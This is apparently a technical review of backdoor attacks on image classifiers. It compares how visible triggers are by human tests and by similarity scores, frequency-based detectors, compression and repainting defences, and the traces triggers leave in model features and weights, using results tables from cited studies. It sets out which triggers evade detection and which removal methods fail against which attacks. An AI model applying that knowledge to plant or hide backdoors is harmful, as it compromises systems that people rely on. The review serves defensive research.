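Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (February 2026) used a different kind of test in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. Their attack targets people who enlarge a small training set with AI-generated pictures. It adds the trigger partway through generating a picture, and the remaining steps make the trigger less visible.

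Twenty people, briefed on what triggers usually look like, saw groups of five images and were asked to pick the triggered one from the four clean ones. One in five matches the attack, which poisons 20% of the target class. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets. Guessing gives a fooling rate of 80% in this test, compared with 50% in the road-sign test.

| Dataset | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
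| Small CIFAR-10 photographs | 80.78% |
| ImageNet photographs | 80.43% |
| Cars | 79.45% |
| Average | 80.22% |

People therefore did no better than guessing. Unlike sorting, this design makes participants choose one image from each group, which prevents them from leaning towards "genuine". It would also have revealed a moderately visible trigger, because people as sensitive as those who inspected WaNet's road signs would have chosen wrongly only about 43% of the time.

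The test included no obvious trigger for comparison, so it doesn't show that these participants could have found one. The pictures were also AI-generated, and Xiang and colleagues note that such pictures already contain small flaws, which make a trigger harder to identify. The same trigger might be easier to find in ordinary photographs.

### Three ways to score similarity

Inspection tests take time and volunteers, so most papers use scores that a program can compute from the clean and triggered images. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

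PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE (mean squared error) is the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a smaller change.

A white 3-by-3 patch in the corner of a mid-grey 32-by-32-pixel image changes nine of the 1,024 pixels by about 127 levels. The MSE is 9 × 127² / 1,024, or about 142, and the PSNR is 26.6 dB. Brightening the whole image by 12 levels gives almost the same PSNR, 26.5 dB. Anyone would notice the white square, but few people would notice that a photograph was slightly brighter.

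PSNR also penalises warps heavily, even though people hardly see them. In the six-pixel row used earlier to explain WaNet, a half-pixel shift changed one value by 40 levels. That gives an MSE of about 267 and a PSNR of 23.9 dB, lower than for the white patch. A whole photograph would usually score better than this row because it has more flat areas, but any shifted edge still lowers the score a lot.

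The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + 6.5)(2σ₁₂ + 58.5) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + 6.5)(σ₁² + σ₂² + 58.5))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in the clean and triggered images, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The two constants keep the formula stable in dark or flat areas. The program averages the result over all windows. Identical images score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and the lowest possible score is −1.

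A trigger's SSIM score depends on the part of the image it covers. SIG's road-sign wave has a variance of about 200. In clear sky with no variation of its own, adding the wave reduces the score to about 58.5 / 258.5, or 0.23. In gravel with a variance of 2,000, the score is still about 0.95. People also see faint patterns more easily on smooth areas than on textured ones.

The third score, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), measures how much two images differ in the internal features a trained neural network computes from them. Its designers weighted each feature using people's judgements of which distorted pictures looked closest to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean larger differences.

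### Why a white square scores well

All three scores usually summarise the whole image in one number, so a small trigger scores well even if it is obvious. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on video in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*. They put a white square in the corner of every frame, covering about 0.9% of it, and computed SSIM separately for windows of 28 by 28 pixels.

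| Trigger | Average window | Worst window |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 0.987 | 0.173 |
| WaNet | 0.933 | 0.842 |

The square is harder to see than the warp when judged by the average similarity score, though this warp was stronger than the one in the original WaNet paper. The order reverses when they are judged by the worst window's score, which is the better guide here because a person needs to notice only one odd spot.

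In March 2026, Abad and colleagues reported whole-image scores for four of the attacks covered here. Their blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture at α = 0.2.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: SSIM | CIFAR-10: LPIPS | Tiny ImageNet: SSIM | Tiny ImageNet: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.942 | 0.018 | 0.937 | 0.107 |
| WaNet | 0.943 | 0.007 | 0.935 | 0.026 |
| Blended | 0.495 | 0.019 | 0.751 | 0.015 |
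| Input-aware | 0.014 | 0.236 | 0.029 | 0.591 |

Images with the input-aware trigger are by far the furthest from their originals on both scores, which supports the earlier judgement that people can see the trigger. But an SSIM near 0 means the triggered image keeps almost none of the original's structure. That seems too low for Nguyen and Tran's version, because its mask confines the pattern to part of the image. Abad and colleagues don't mention a mask in their version, so their trigger may have been easier to see.

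The other scores don't match the inspection tests well. The patch and the warp are equally close to the original by SSIM, but on road signs people missed 8.7% of the patches and 38.6% of the warps. The blended cartoon has the best LPIPS of the four on Tiny ImageNet, but people caught at least 98% of the blended images in both sorting tests. The images in those tests may have used a different blend ratio.

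Abad and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that people can generally see a change once LPIPS exceeds 0.5. By that rule, people would not see the white patch on either dataset or the input-aware trigger on CIFAR-10. The threshold is too lenient for small, sharp changes.

They applied the same rule to the alternative triggers they had searched for in each backdoored model. These scored below 0.29 on LPIPS, and the paper describes them as consistently stealthy. But their SSIM was never above 0.28, well below that of the blended cartoon. The scores also hardly depended on how much each pixel was allowed to change. For the CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, LPIPS was 0.127 whether the limit was 8 levels or 32, and SSIM fell only from 0.252 to 0.219. Raising the limit fourfold would normally make a much larger difference, so something else, such as how the images were prepared for scoring, may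 have influenced the results.

### When the scores disagree

*IU* contains an even clearer disagreement. The attack gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own faint pattern, so that the attacker can choose any label at test time. Lin and colleagues compared it with an older attack of the same kind, which blends in a visible pattern. They trained several versions of IU, each with a different minimum PSNR:

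| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older blended pattern | 19.30 dB | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, minimum 26 dB | 26.42 dB | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, minimum 28 dB | 28.70 dB | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, minimum 30 dB | 30.00 dB | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, minimum 34 dB | 34.10 dB | 0.906 | 0.191 |

With a minimum PSNR of 26 dB, IU's mean squared error is only about a fifth of the older pattern's, but its SSIM and LPIPS are both worse. At 28 dB, its error is still lower and the other two scores are still worse. IU is better on all three only from 30 dB, and raising the minimum makes the attack less successful. A paper could therefore present the 26 dB version as a large improvement by reporting only PSNR, or as worse than the older pattern by reporting only SSIM or LPIPS.

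Lin and colleagues' training method probably contributes to this. Their loss penalises any pattern whose PSNR falls below a set minimum, but includes neither of the other two scores. PSNR treats a change of 10 levels the same in clear sky as in gravel, so the penalty does not steer the pattern away from smooth areas. A high PSNR for such a trigger mainly shows that the training met this minimum.

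## Traces in the image that software can find

All three similarity scores compare a triggered image with its clean original, which a defender screening incoming images doesn't have. A program can instead check whether a single image has the statistics of an ordinary photograph, usually by splitting the image into frequencies.

### A row of eight pixels

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of waves. Eight pixels need eight waves. Wave 0 is flat and sets the overall brightness, wave 1 makes half a cycle across the row, and each later wave adds another half cycle. Wave 7 switches between light and dark at every pixel. The weight of wave k is

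X(k) = c(k) · Σ x(n) · cos(π(2n + 1)k / 16)

The sum runs over the eight pixels, numbered n = 0 to 7. The constant c(k) is 1/√8 for wave 0 and 1/2 for the others.

Take a row that brightens steadily through the values 100, 104, 108 and so on up to 128. Then raise its fourth pixel by 40 levels. These are the sizes of the weights, ignoring plus and minus signs:

| Wave | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
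|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth row | 322 | 26 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel raised | 337 | 22 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 20 |

The smooth row has almost nothing beyond wave 1. The spike changes every wave, because a change at a single pixel is made up of both slow and fast waves.

For a whole image, the program applies the transform along the rows and then down the columns. The result is a grid with the slowest waves in the top left corner and the fastest in the bottom right.

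In most photographs, brightness changes gradually across surfaces such as a face or a wall, and sharp edges take up little of the picture. On average, an image's power at a given frequency falls roughly with the square of that frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. A trigger that adds high-frequency waves therefore changes a part of the spectrum that is normally almost empty.

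### A detector trained on imitation triggers

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, examined eight triggers and found that all of them left strong high-frequency traces in the images' averaged frequency spectra. Five were the BadNets patch, the Hello Kitty blend, a square and a watermark from TrojanNN, and a natural picture pasted into the image. Two were the computed patterns of Li, Xue and colleagues, one faint and spread out and the other limited to a few pixels. The last was a facial feature, such as a smile, made by a GAN.

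The researchers then trained a detector without any of these triggers. They altered clean images by adding a white block, a coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint copy of another image. The detector learned to distinguish the DCT of these altered images from that of clean ones, without using the classifier under attack.

The table shows the share of triggered images the detector caught. Half of each test set was clean, so the false-alarm rates in the last row follow from its overall accuracy.

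| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 90.50% | 92.55% | 96.94% |
| TrojanNN square | 99.82% | 99.94% | 100% |
| TrojanNN watermark | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural picture | 99.61% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.30% | 99.43% | 100% |
| Computed, faint and spread out | 99.99% | 100% | – |
| Computed, few pixels | 100% | 99.94% | – |
| GAN-made facial feature | – | – | 100% |
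| False alarms | 2.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The paper emphasises the average of the 20 detection rates, which is 98.50%. The plainly visible patch was the hardest trigger to detect, while the faint computed pattern was among the easiest. A similar detector given pixels instead of frequencies detected only 1.38% of the patches on CIFAR-10 and none of the few-pixel patterns.

As with human inspectors, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when triggered images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 road signs carried a trigger, the detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 1,200 clean signs. The false-alarm rate for faces was also about 12% in the GAN test, compared with 1.4% in the other face tests.

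The detector was not trained on the test triggers, but the alterations it was trained on were similar to some of them. A random white block resembles a BadNets patch, and a faint copy of another image resembles a blend. The result is therefore good evidence that the detector can recognise new examples of familiar kinds of trigger, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a new kind.

Detection also depended on the type of picture. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 caught at least 96% of the road signs carrying each trigger, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced the false alarm rate to about 17% in most tests, but detection of the blended cartoon fell from 96.18% to 45.67%.

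Detection was easier on larger images because they have more high-frequency discrete cosine transform (DCT) values. A simple weighted sum of these values was enough for the 224-pixel-wide face images. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of model caught only 28.41% of the BadNets patches, and Zeng and colleagues needed a network with six convolutional layers.

### Where the traces come from

The DCT of a sum is the sum of the DCTs, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's spectrum to the image's. A small patch spreads its energy over both slow and fast waves, like the spike in the eight-pixel row. The faint computed pattern changes abruptly from pixel to pixel, so it consists largely of fast waves.

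In blended images, the cartoon's sharp outlines are a likelier source of the traces than the mixing of two unrelated pictures. Zeng and colleagues suggested that such mixing makes neighbouring pixels differ more, but that can't be the whole explanation. Blending two photographs with typical spectra at α = 0.2 leaves on average 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the original high-frequency energy. Even adding the second photograph at that strength without dimming the first would raise the energy by only 4%.

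A GAN builds a large picture from a small grid of numbers, and the steps that enlarge the grid leave regular high-frequency patterns in the triggers it makes. The generators in the input-aware attack and LIRA also enlarge a small grid, but Zeng and colleagues tested neither attack.

### Smooth triggers

The researchers next tried to build triggers without these traces. Simply blurring random patches and natural pictures worked poorly on CIFAR-10, with an average attack success rate of 75.54% and clean accuracy of 76.29%.

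Their better method started from a blank pattern and a classifier trained on clean images. For each image in turn, a program computed the change that would push the classifier towards a target label, removed the high-frequency components of that change and added the rest to the pattern. It periodically switched the target to whichever wrong label the pattern produced most often. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the finished pattern succeeded on 97.25% of images. Accuracy on clean images was 84.54%, about one point below that of a model trained without poisoned data.

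On road signs, the original detector detected only 55.31% of the images with a smooth trigger. Training it further on such images raised the detection rate to 85.53%. Attack success fell from 97.86% to 13.27% when the improved detector rejected suspicious inputs.

The detector's ability to catch unfamiliar triggers depended on the examples used for this extra training. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on a blurred patch on CIFAR-10, it learned to detect that patch but missed other smooth patterns. When they used the optimised trigger instead, it caught 89.37% of blurred triggers, which were not in its training data. To explain this, they measured the distance between each kind of triggered image and clean images in the detector's internal features. Images with the optimised trigger were closest to clean ones, so a boundary that excluded them also excluded most of the other triggered images.

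### The wave and the warp

Zeng and colleagues didn't test SIG or WaNet, so the 98.50% says nothing about either.

SIG's road-sign wave is smoother than a patch, but its frequency is not especially low. It completes six cycles across 32 pixels, which corresponds to about wave 12 on a scale from 0 to 31. The wave concentrates its energy near that frequency, whereas a patch spreads its energy across many frequencies. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) compared spectra averaged over 10,000 images and found that SIG changed the clean spectrum more than triggers designed in the frequency domain did.

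*LADDER* (2024) reduced the averaged spectrum to a single slope, which was smaller for clean CIFAR-10 images than for triggered ones. Both results are averages over many images, so they don't guarantee that a detector can classify a single image correctly.

WaNet warps the image instead of adding a pattern, and the available measurement suggests that this leaves a weak trace. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* compared clean and triggered road signs using a standard set of filters for detecting hidden messages. Most of these filters respond to fine detail. WaNet's distance from clean images was 0.628, and the paper treats distances up to 5 as negligible. This doesn't show how a detector trained on warped images would perform.

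### What ordinary processing does to a faint trigger

The high frequencies that expose a trigger are also the first that image compression removes. JPEG applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. The steps are generally larger for higher frequencies, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

In the row with the raised pixel, a step of 50 for waves 2 to 7 would round all six of their weights to 0. If waves 0 and 1 were unchanged, the 40-level spike would become a brightening of 3 to 7 levels across the whole row.

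Wang and colleagues, who made the flower and harness triggers, tested several attacks on dog photographs by blurring the test images, compressing them at JPEG qualities from 1 to 30, or adding random noise with a standard deviation of up to 28 levels. Compression and noise disabled "almost all invisible triggers". Heavy blur also defeated some visible ones, but the red flower held up best overall.

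These conditions were harsh. JPEG quality commonly defaults to 75, so a trigger that fails at 30 or below might still survive an ordinary upload. Some triggers do fail under much milder compression. The input-aware trigger no longer worked at a quality of 75, and the one-pixel checkerboard no longer worked at 85. Saving an image to an 8-bit file is enough to erase LIRA's trigger at its smallest settings.

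The test in which Wang and colleagues photographed printed dog pictures covered more triggers than the flower and ISSBA's message, and a set of food pictures as well. The visible trigger for the food was nuts:

| Trigger | Dogs: clean accuracy | Dogs: attack success | Food: clean accuracy | Food: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 88.10% | 0% | 40.00% | 6.67% |
| Blended | 83.33% | 26.19% | 63.33% | 33.33% |
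| SIG | 90.48% | 9.52% | 70.00% | 33.33% |
| Input-aware | 83.33% | 0% | 76.67% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 80.95% | 0% | 63.33% | 6.67% |
| WaNet | 33.33% | 76.19% | 50.00% | 20.00% |
| Flower or nuts | 92.86% | 97.62% | 66.67% | 93.33% |

WaNet's 76.19% is hard to interpret, because that model also misclassified two-thirds of the clean photographs and may have given many of them the target label. In Nguyen and Tran's own test, the warp survived being photographed from a screen with a phone, but the pictures were small and had been enlarged on the screen, which probably made the warp easier to record.

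### Claims of survival

Compressing the training images as well as the test images gives the network a chance to learn whatever is left of the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* did this with three attacks, using four network designs and three datasets. Besides WaNet, it tested FTrojan, which makes small changes to chosen frequencies, and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels. After JPEG compression, the success rates were:

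| Attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 10.82% | 31.38% |
| BppAttack | 12.97% | 43.92% |
| WaNet | 17.37% | 86.29% |

WaNet did best, but its results varied widely between networks, from 17.37% to 73.29% on CIFAR-10. FTrojan's rates on that dataset were all about 11%, close to chance for ten classes. The paper attributes WaNet's advantage to the warp being less sensitive to compression than the other changes.

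Attackers can also prepare for compression. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reported almost no loss of attack success on CIFAR-10 at JPEG qualities above 30, but one version with a noise trigger performed poorly in another test when the quality fell below 50. Attacks of this type usually need control of the training, so their results don't apply to an attacker who can only supply images.

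With a data-only attack, the attacker can change the pattern instead. Yang and colleagues tested their checkerboard by removing the highest-frequency DCT components from the images. At twice its training strength, the one-pixel version still succeeded on 95.53% of images when a small share of components was removed, but on fewer than 4% when more were removed. The coarser version resisted this filtering much better, as it had resisted JPEG compression.

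### Repainting suspicious regions

Compression and blur treat the whole image the same way, so they can damage its content along with the trigger. In September 2026, *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) proposed changing just the parts that seem to control the classifier's answer. Its defence, TRIM, needs only to send images to the classifier and receive labels. It requires no access to the classifier's weights or training data, and no set of clean images.

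TRIM first uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, to divide the image into regions. It ignores regions covering more than a quarter of the picture, since these probably show the main object or the background. It then paints over each remaining region in turn, filling the gap with plausible content, and runs the classifier on the result. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the suspicious regions in the original image and classifies the result.

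TRIM saves time by storing a numerical description of each region it has tested and reusing the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it needed to repaint and test only about 10% of the regions.

| Test | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five attacks | 97.94% | 3.77% | 91.89% | 85.83% |
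| ImageNet-10, average of five attacks | 78.45% | 5.06% | 81.58% | 76.81% |
| CIFAR-10, two patches | 91.56% | 3.45% | 89.73% | 84.13% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in scattered pieces | 88.21% | 2.03% | 86.45% | 84.56% |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 98.12% | 16.34% | 90.56% | 86.03% |
| ImageNet-10, added object | 91.61% | 5.13% | 84.17% | 78.73% |

One of the five attacks on ImageNet-10, a set of ten classes of larger photographs, succeeded 10.46% of the time before any defence, which is about the level of chance. For the other four attacks, the defence reduced the average success rate from 95.45% to 4.84%.

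The input-aware trigger was the hardest to remove. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggested that such varied patterns are difficult to isolate and rarely match a stored region. TRIM may also miss two patches that can each produce the target label alone, because painting over one leaves the label unchanged.

The defence can also be slow and sensitive to its settings. Repainting with an image-generation model took 5.87 seconds per reconstruction, compared with 0.02 seconds for a simpler method. In a test with a 24-by-24-pixel patch, raising the share of regions selected for repainting from 0.15 to 0.50 cut clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and raised the remaining attack success from 3.6% to 12.1%.

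It is unclear whether TRIM works on a trigger that covers the whole image. In the main tests, TRIM reduced the success rate of a "Blended" attack on CIFAR-10 to 6.13%. But the paper describes the triggers in those tests as 3 by 3 pixels, so the Blended trigger may have been a small tinted patch. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test SIG, WaNet, ISSBA or LIRA.

In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested BDMAE, an older defence that finds and repaints suspicious regions. Their results give reason to doubt that it works well against triggers that cover the whole image. On CIFAR-10, it cut the BadNets patch's success rate to 0.66%, but the rate was still 57.27% for WaNet, which warps the image, and 97.00% for a cartoon blended fairly faintly across the whole image (blend ratio 0.1).

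Their own defence, published in October 2026, processes the entire image. It records what the picture shows, blurs the picture, and uses an image-generation model to restore the detail from that record. This reduced the cartoon trigger's success rate to 2.37% and WaNet's to 1.41%. The WaNet version used a control grid as fine as the image, so the test covered a rough pixel-by-pixel jitter rather than the original smooth bend. On road signs, the same defence cut WaNet's success rate from 99.93% to 5.68%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.13% to 81.64%.

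### Faintness against survival

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, so a trigger hidden in that detail is likely to disappear too. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard needed larger squares to withstand compression. WaNet can partly avoid this problem, probably because it moves edges that JPEG has to preserve for the picture to look right.

A visible trigger can still fail when the image changes. The visible BadNets patch failed on every photographed dog print. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used real objects worn on the face, and the attack success rate often stayed high even when image damage noticeably reduced the classifier's accuracy. But an earring was much less effective than the other six objects, even without such damage. Whether the network recognises a changed trigger depends on the trigger's shape and the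 training examples as well as the trigger's strength.

The evidence supports a trade-off for faint patterns added to the pixels, especially fine-grained ones. An attacker can make such a pattern coarser or stronger, but this makes it easier to see. The attacker can also train the network on damaged copies of the images, but this usually requires control of the training.

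## Traces inside the model

Compressing or repainting a picture can remove a trigger only from that picture. A defender with access to the model can also examine what the trigger does inside it. LIRA changes each brightness value by little more than one level, but that change must switch the model's answer from "ship" to "airplane". To do this, the network must amplify the tiny difference in the pixels into a large one somewhere before its output.

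Researchers look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal features and in its weights. A feature-space trace is a difference between the internal features of clean and triggered images, and it appears only when a triggered image passes through the network. A parameter-space trace is something unusual in the weights, such as a few neurons that respond strongly to the trigger. Anyone who has the model file can examine the weights without a triggered image.

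### A neuron that responds to the trigger

Suppose the last layer before the output has only three neurons. One responds to wings, one to hulls and one mainly to the trigger. The airplane score is the wing value plus twice the trigger value, and the ship score is the hull value.

| | Wing neuron | Hull neuron | Trigger neuron | Airplane score | Ship score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ship | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
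| Same ship with the trigger | 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

The feature-space trace is the jump from 0.1 to 3.0. The parameter-space trace includes the weight of 2 that connects the trigger neuron to "airplane", and the weights in earlier layers that produce the jump in response to an invisible change in the image.

Two measures of these traces recur in the research. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average change in a neuron's output when the trigger is added, which is 2.9 for the trigger neuron here. Computing TAC requires the trigger, so it is useful to researchers but not to most defenders. UCLC is an upper limit on how much a channel, the part of a layer that produces one feature map, can amplify a change in its input. It can be computed from the weights alone.

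### Nine ways to remove a backdoor

In January 2025, Xu and colleagues argued that attackers had worked hard to hide triggers in images and features but had neglected the weights. They assembled 12 attacks and 17 defences. Nine of the defences try to remove a backdoor, five inspect a model, two screen incoming images and one intervenes during training.

Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 tested the nine removal methods against all 12 attacks. It used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and most attacks poisoned 5% of the training set. Fine-Pruning and one other method had 2,500 clean training images, one method needed none, and the rest had 500.

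Four of the nine methods delete neurons:

- Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that are idle on clean images, then fine-tunes the model.
- ANP adds noise to the neurons' weights, chosen to activate a backdoor, and deletes the neurons most sensitive to it.
- RNP makes the model unlearn clean images and then relearn them, which exposes neurons that the normal task doesn't need.
- CLP deletes channels with an unusually high UCLC and uses no images at all.

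The other five retrain the model. The simplest is fine-tuning on clean images. FT-SAM also adjusts unusually large weights, and I-BAU trains the model to resist image changes that cause it to misclassify. FST pushes the features away from those of the backdoored model, while BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

These are the attack success rates afterwards:

| Defence | Patch | Blended | Input-aware | WaNet |
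|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97.10% | 99.37% |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.71% | 99.99% | 1.22% | 4.60% |
| ANP | 1.06% | 0.33% | 0.71% | 0.49% |
| RNP | 13.82% | 57.98% | 0.42% | 3.17% |
| CLP | 49.02% | 0.54% | 0.74% | 2.12% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.96% | 99.61% | 2.16% | 0.99% |
| FT-SAM | 2.84% | 1.73% | 2.87% | 1.03% |
| I-BAU | 76.02% | 8.84% | 15.68% | 0.81% |
| FST | 13.10% | 100% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
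| BTI-DBF | 13.12% | 100% | 1.59% | 4.89% |

Every method cut WaNet's success rate below 5%. Plain fine-tuning on 500 images was enough to do this, although it hardly affected the success rate of the blended cartoon trigger. The pruning methods lowered the model's clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points, and the retraining methods lowered it by 3.1 points.

Each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one of the nine methods. To find out why, Xu and colleagues used the actual triggers to compute every neuron's TAC, then deleted those above a threshold. For all ten attacks they tested this way, some threshold removed the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. A defender couldn't do this without the trigger, but the result shows that these backdoors depended on neurons the model didn't need for its normal task. The researchers also designed an attack that spreads the backdoor over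 many neurons, and it survived the removal methods much better.

Xu and colleagues suspected that faint triggers fare worse because a small change to the pixels needs more influential features to change the label. This is plausible for WaNet but can't explain the input-aware attack, whose triggers are easy to see. Both attacks train the classifier to ignore triggers that are almost right, such as one made for another image or a warp with added noise. Perhaps this training creates specialised neurons that are easy to separate from the rest, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

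### LIRA and a shortcut in the features

Xu and colleagues didn't test LIRA. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues compared nine backdoor removal methods on it in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). One of the nine was their own, which applies the idea behind Neural Cleanse to features instead of pixels.

For each class k, their method finds the shortest shift s that, when added to the features of every clean image, makes the model choose class k. With h for an image's features and w for the weights that turn features into a class score, the program minimises the length of s under the condition

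(w_k − w_j) · (h + s) ≥ 0

for every clean image and every other class j. In the three-neuron example, the shortest shift that moves the clean ship into the airplane class has a length of about 1.3. If the trigger neuron had no connection to "airplane", the shift would have to be about 2.5. A backdoor therefore makes its target class unusually easy to reach.

The program then expresses each class's shift length as a number of standard deviations from the average. With ten classes, this score can't go below −3. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored −2.92 for the input-aware attack, −2.91 for WaNet and −2.62 for LIRA, while no other class in those models scored below −0.34. The lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. The shortcut was therefore clearly visible in the features, even though Neural Cleanse couldn't find it as a small pattern of pixels.

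The method needs a suitable cut-off, which a defender would have to choose without knowing whether the model had a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues used −2 for CIFAR-10 and road signs, but −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where even a clean model had a class at −2.45.

After identifying the target class, the method retrains the model to give the correct label even when the shift is added. The table compares it with the six methods that both groups tested. All had access to 2,500 images, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, although CLP uses no images.

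| Defence | Input-aware | WaNet | LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.81% | 99.59% | 99.98% |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.32% | 0.79% | 0.24% |
| ANP | 0.83% | 1.48% | 99.93% |
| RNP | 1.27% | 87.78% | 90.98% |
| CLP | 7.39% | 100% | 3.86% |
| FT-SAM | 1.01% | 1.28% | 0.50% |
| FST | 0.98% | 2.23% | 19.88% |
| Feature shift | 0.38% | 0.52% | 0.11% |

Doan and colleagues had reported that Fine-Pruning couldn't remove LIRA without destroying clean accuracy. Here, Fine-Pruning cut the attack's success rate to 0.24% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.29% to 93.88%. But ANP had almost no effect on LIRA and RNP had little, so the backdoor still worked after either defense.

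The LIRA model in this test was also trained differently from the original. Iwahana and colleagues trained all their backdoored models for 100 passes through the data with a poisoning rate of 10%, whereas Doan and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes and used every image both with and without a trigger. The longer training might make the backdoor harder to remove.

The two groups' results for WaNet differ sharply, even though both used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. After RNP, the attack success rate was 3.17% in one study and 87.78% in the other. CLP worked well for Xu and colleagues, but in Iwahana and colleagues' test it reduced clean accuracy to 10.23%. The pruned model in that test evidently gave almost every image the target label, which explains the 100% attack success rate.

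### Measuring images, features and weights

A removal method can fail because it is poorly tuned, so its failure doesn't prove that the backdoor left no trace. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces directly in October 2026. They trained ResNet-18 models with ten attacks on four datasets, mostly at two poisoning rates, which gave 76 combinations.

They used ten measures for the images, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. For the features, they used the Wasserstein distance, as in Doan and colleagues' sequel to LIRA, and the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when clean and triggered images form two separate clusters. They added a measure that compares triggered images with clean images of the target class, separately for each original class. For the weights, they used UCLC, TAC and a measure that combines the two.

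They then ranked the results within each dataset on a scale where 0 is the smallest trace. The averages for five of the attacks were:

| Attack | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

WaNet leaves a smaller mark on the image than most of the ten attacks, but its average trace in the weights is the same as the BadNets patch's. Adap-Patch shows the opposite pattern. It adds some triggered images with correct labels to the training set, so that the features of clean and triggered images overlap. No attack left the smallest trace in all three places (image, features and weights).

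The weights column combines measures that can disagree. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned, WaNet's TAC was 10.7, compared with 3.90 for the patch and 3.05 for the cartoon. Its UCLC was 6.33, barely above the 6.09 of a clean model. Some neurons therefore reacted strongly to the warp, but a defender who had only the weights would have seen little unusual. That might be one reason CLP, which relies on UCLC, gave erratic results against WaNet.

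The feature measures also give conflicting results. In the same CIFAR-10 models, WaNet was better hidden than the blended cartoon by the silhouette score, but less well hidden by the class-by-class measure. WaNet's triggered images form subgroups by original class. This makes their cluster looser, which lowers the silhouette score even if each subgroup is still some distance from the clean images.

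Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, followed models through training and reached another ranking. They estimated how much information the features kept about the image and about the model's prediction, then measured how far the target class departed from the others. The visible BadNets patch generally produced one of the smallest departures, while WaNet and the blended trigger produced larger ones. By Tajalli and colleagues' silhouette score, however, the patch stood out more than WaNet on CIFAR-10.

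Tajalli and colleagues computed rank correlations over the 76 combinations to test whether one score could replace the others. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank the attacks identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.66 between pairs of image measures, but −0.11 between image and feature measures and −0.24 between image and weight measures. A low LPIPS therefore doesn't imply a small trace inside the model.

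The negative values are only weak evidence that hiding a trigger in the image makes it more obvious in the weights, because the 95% confidence interval for the −0.24 runs from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. The evidence that the measures aren't interchangeable is stronger. Agreement between measures of the same place was 0.50 higher on average than agreement between measures of different places, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

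### After the known trigger stops working

In March 2026, Abad and colleagues argued that the usual test of a repair, whether the original trigger still works, is not enough, because other changes to an image can push its features in the same direction.

They estimated that direction by subtracting the average features of clean images from the average features of triggered ones. In the three-neuron example, it would point almost entirely along the trigger neuron. They then moved the features of 100 clean images in a BadNets model along this direction without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

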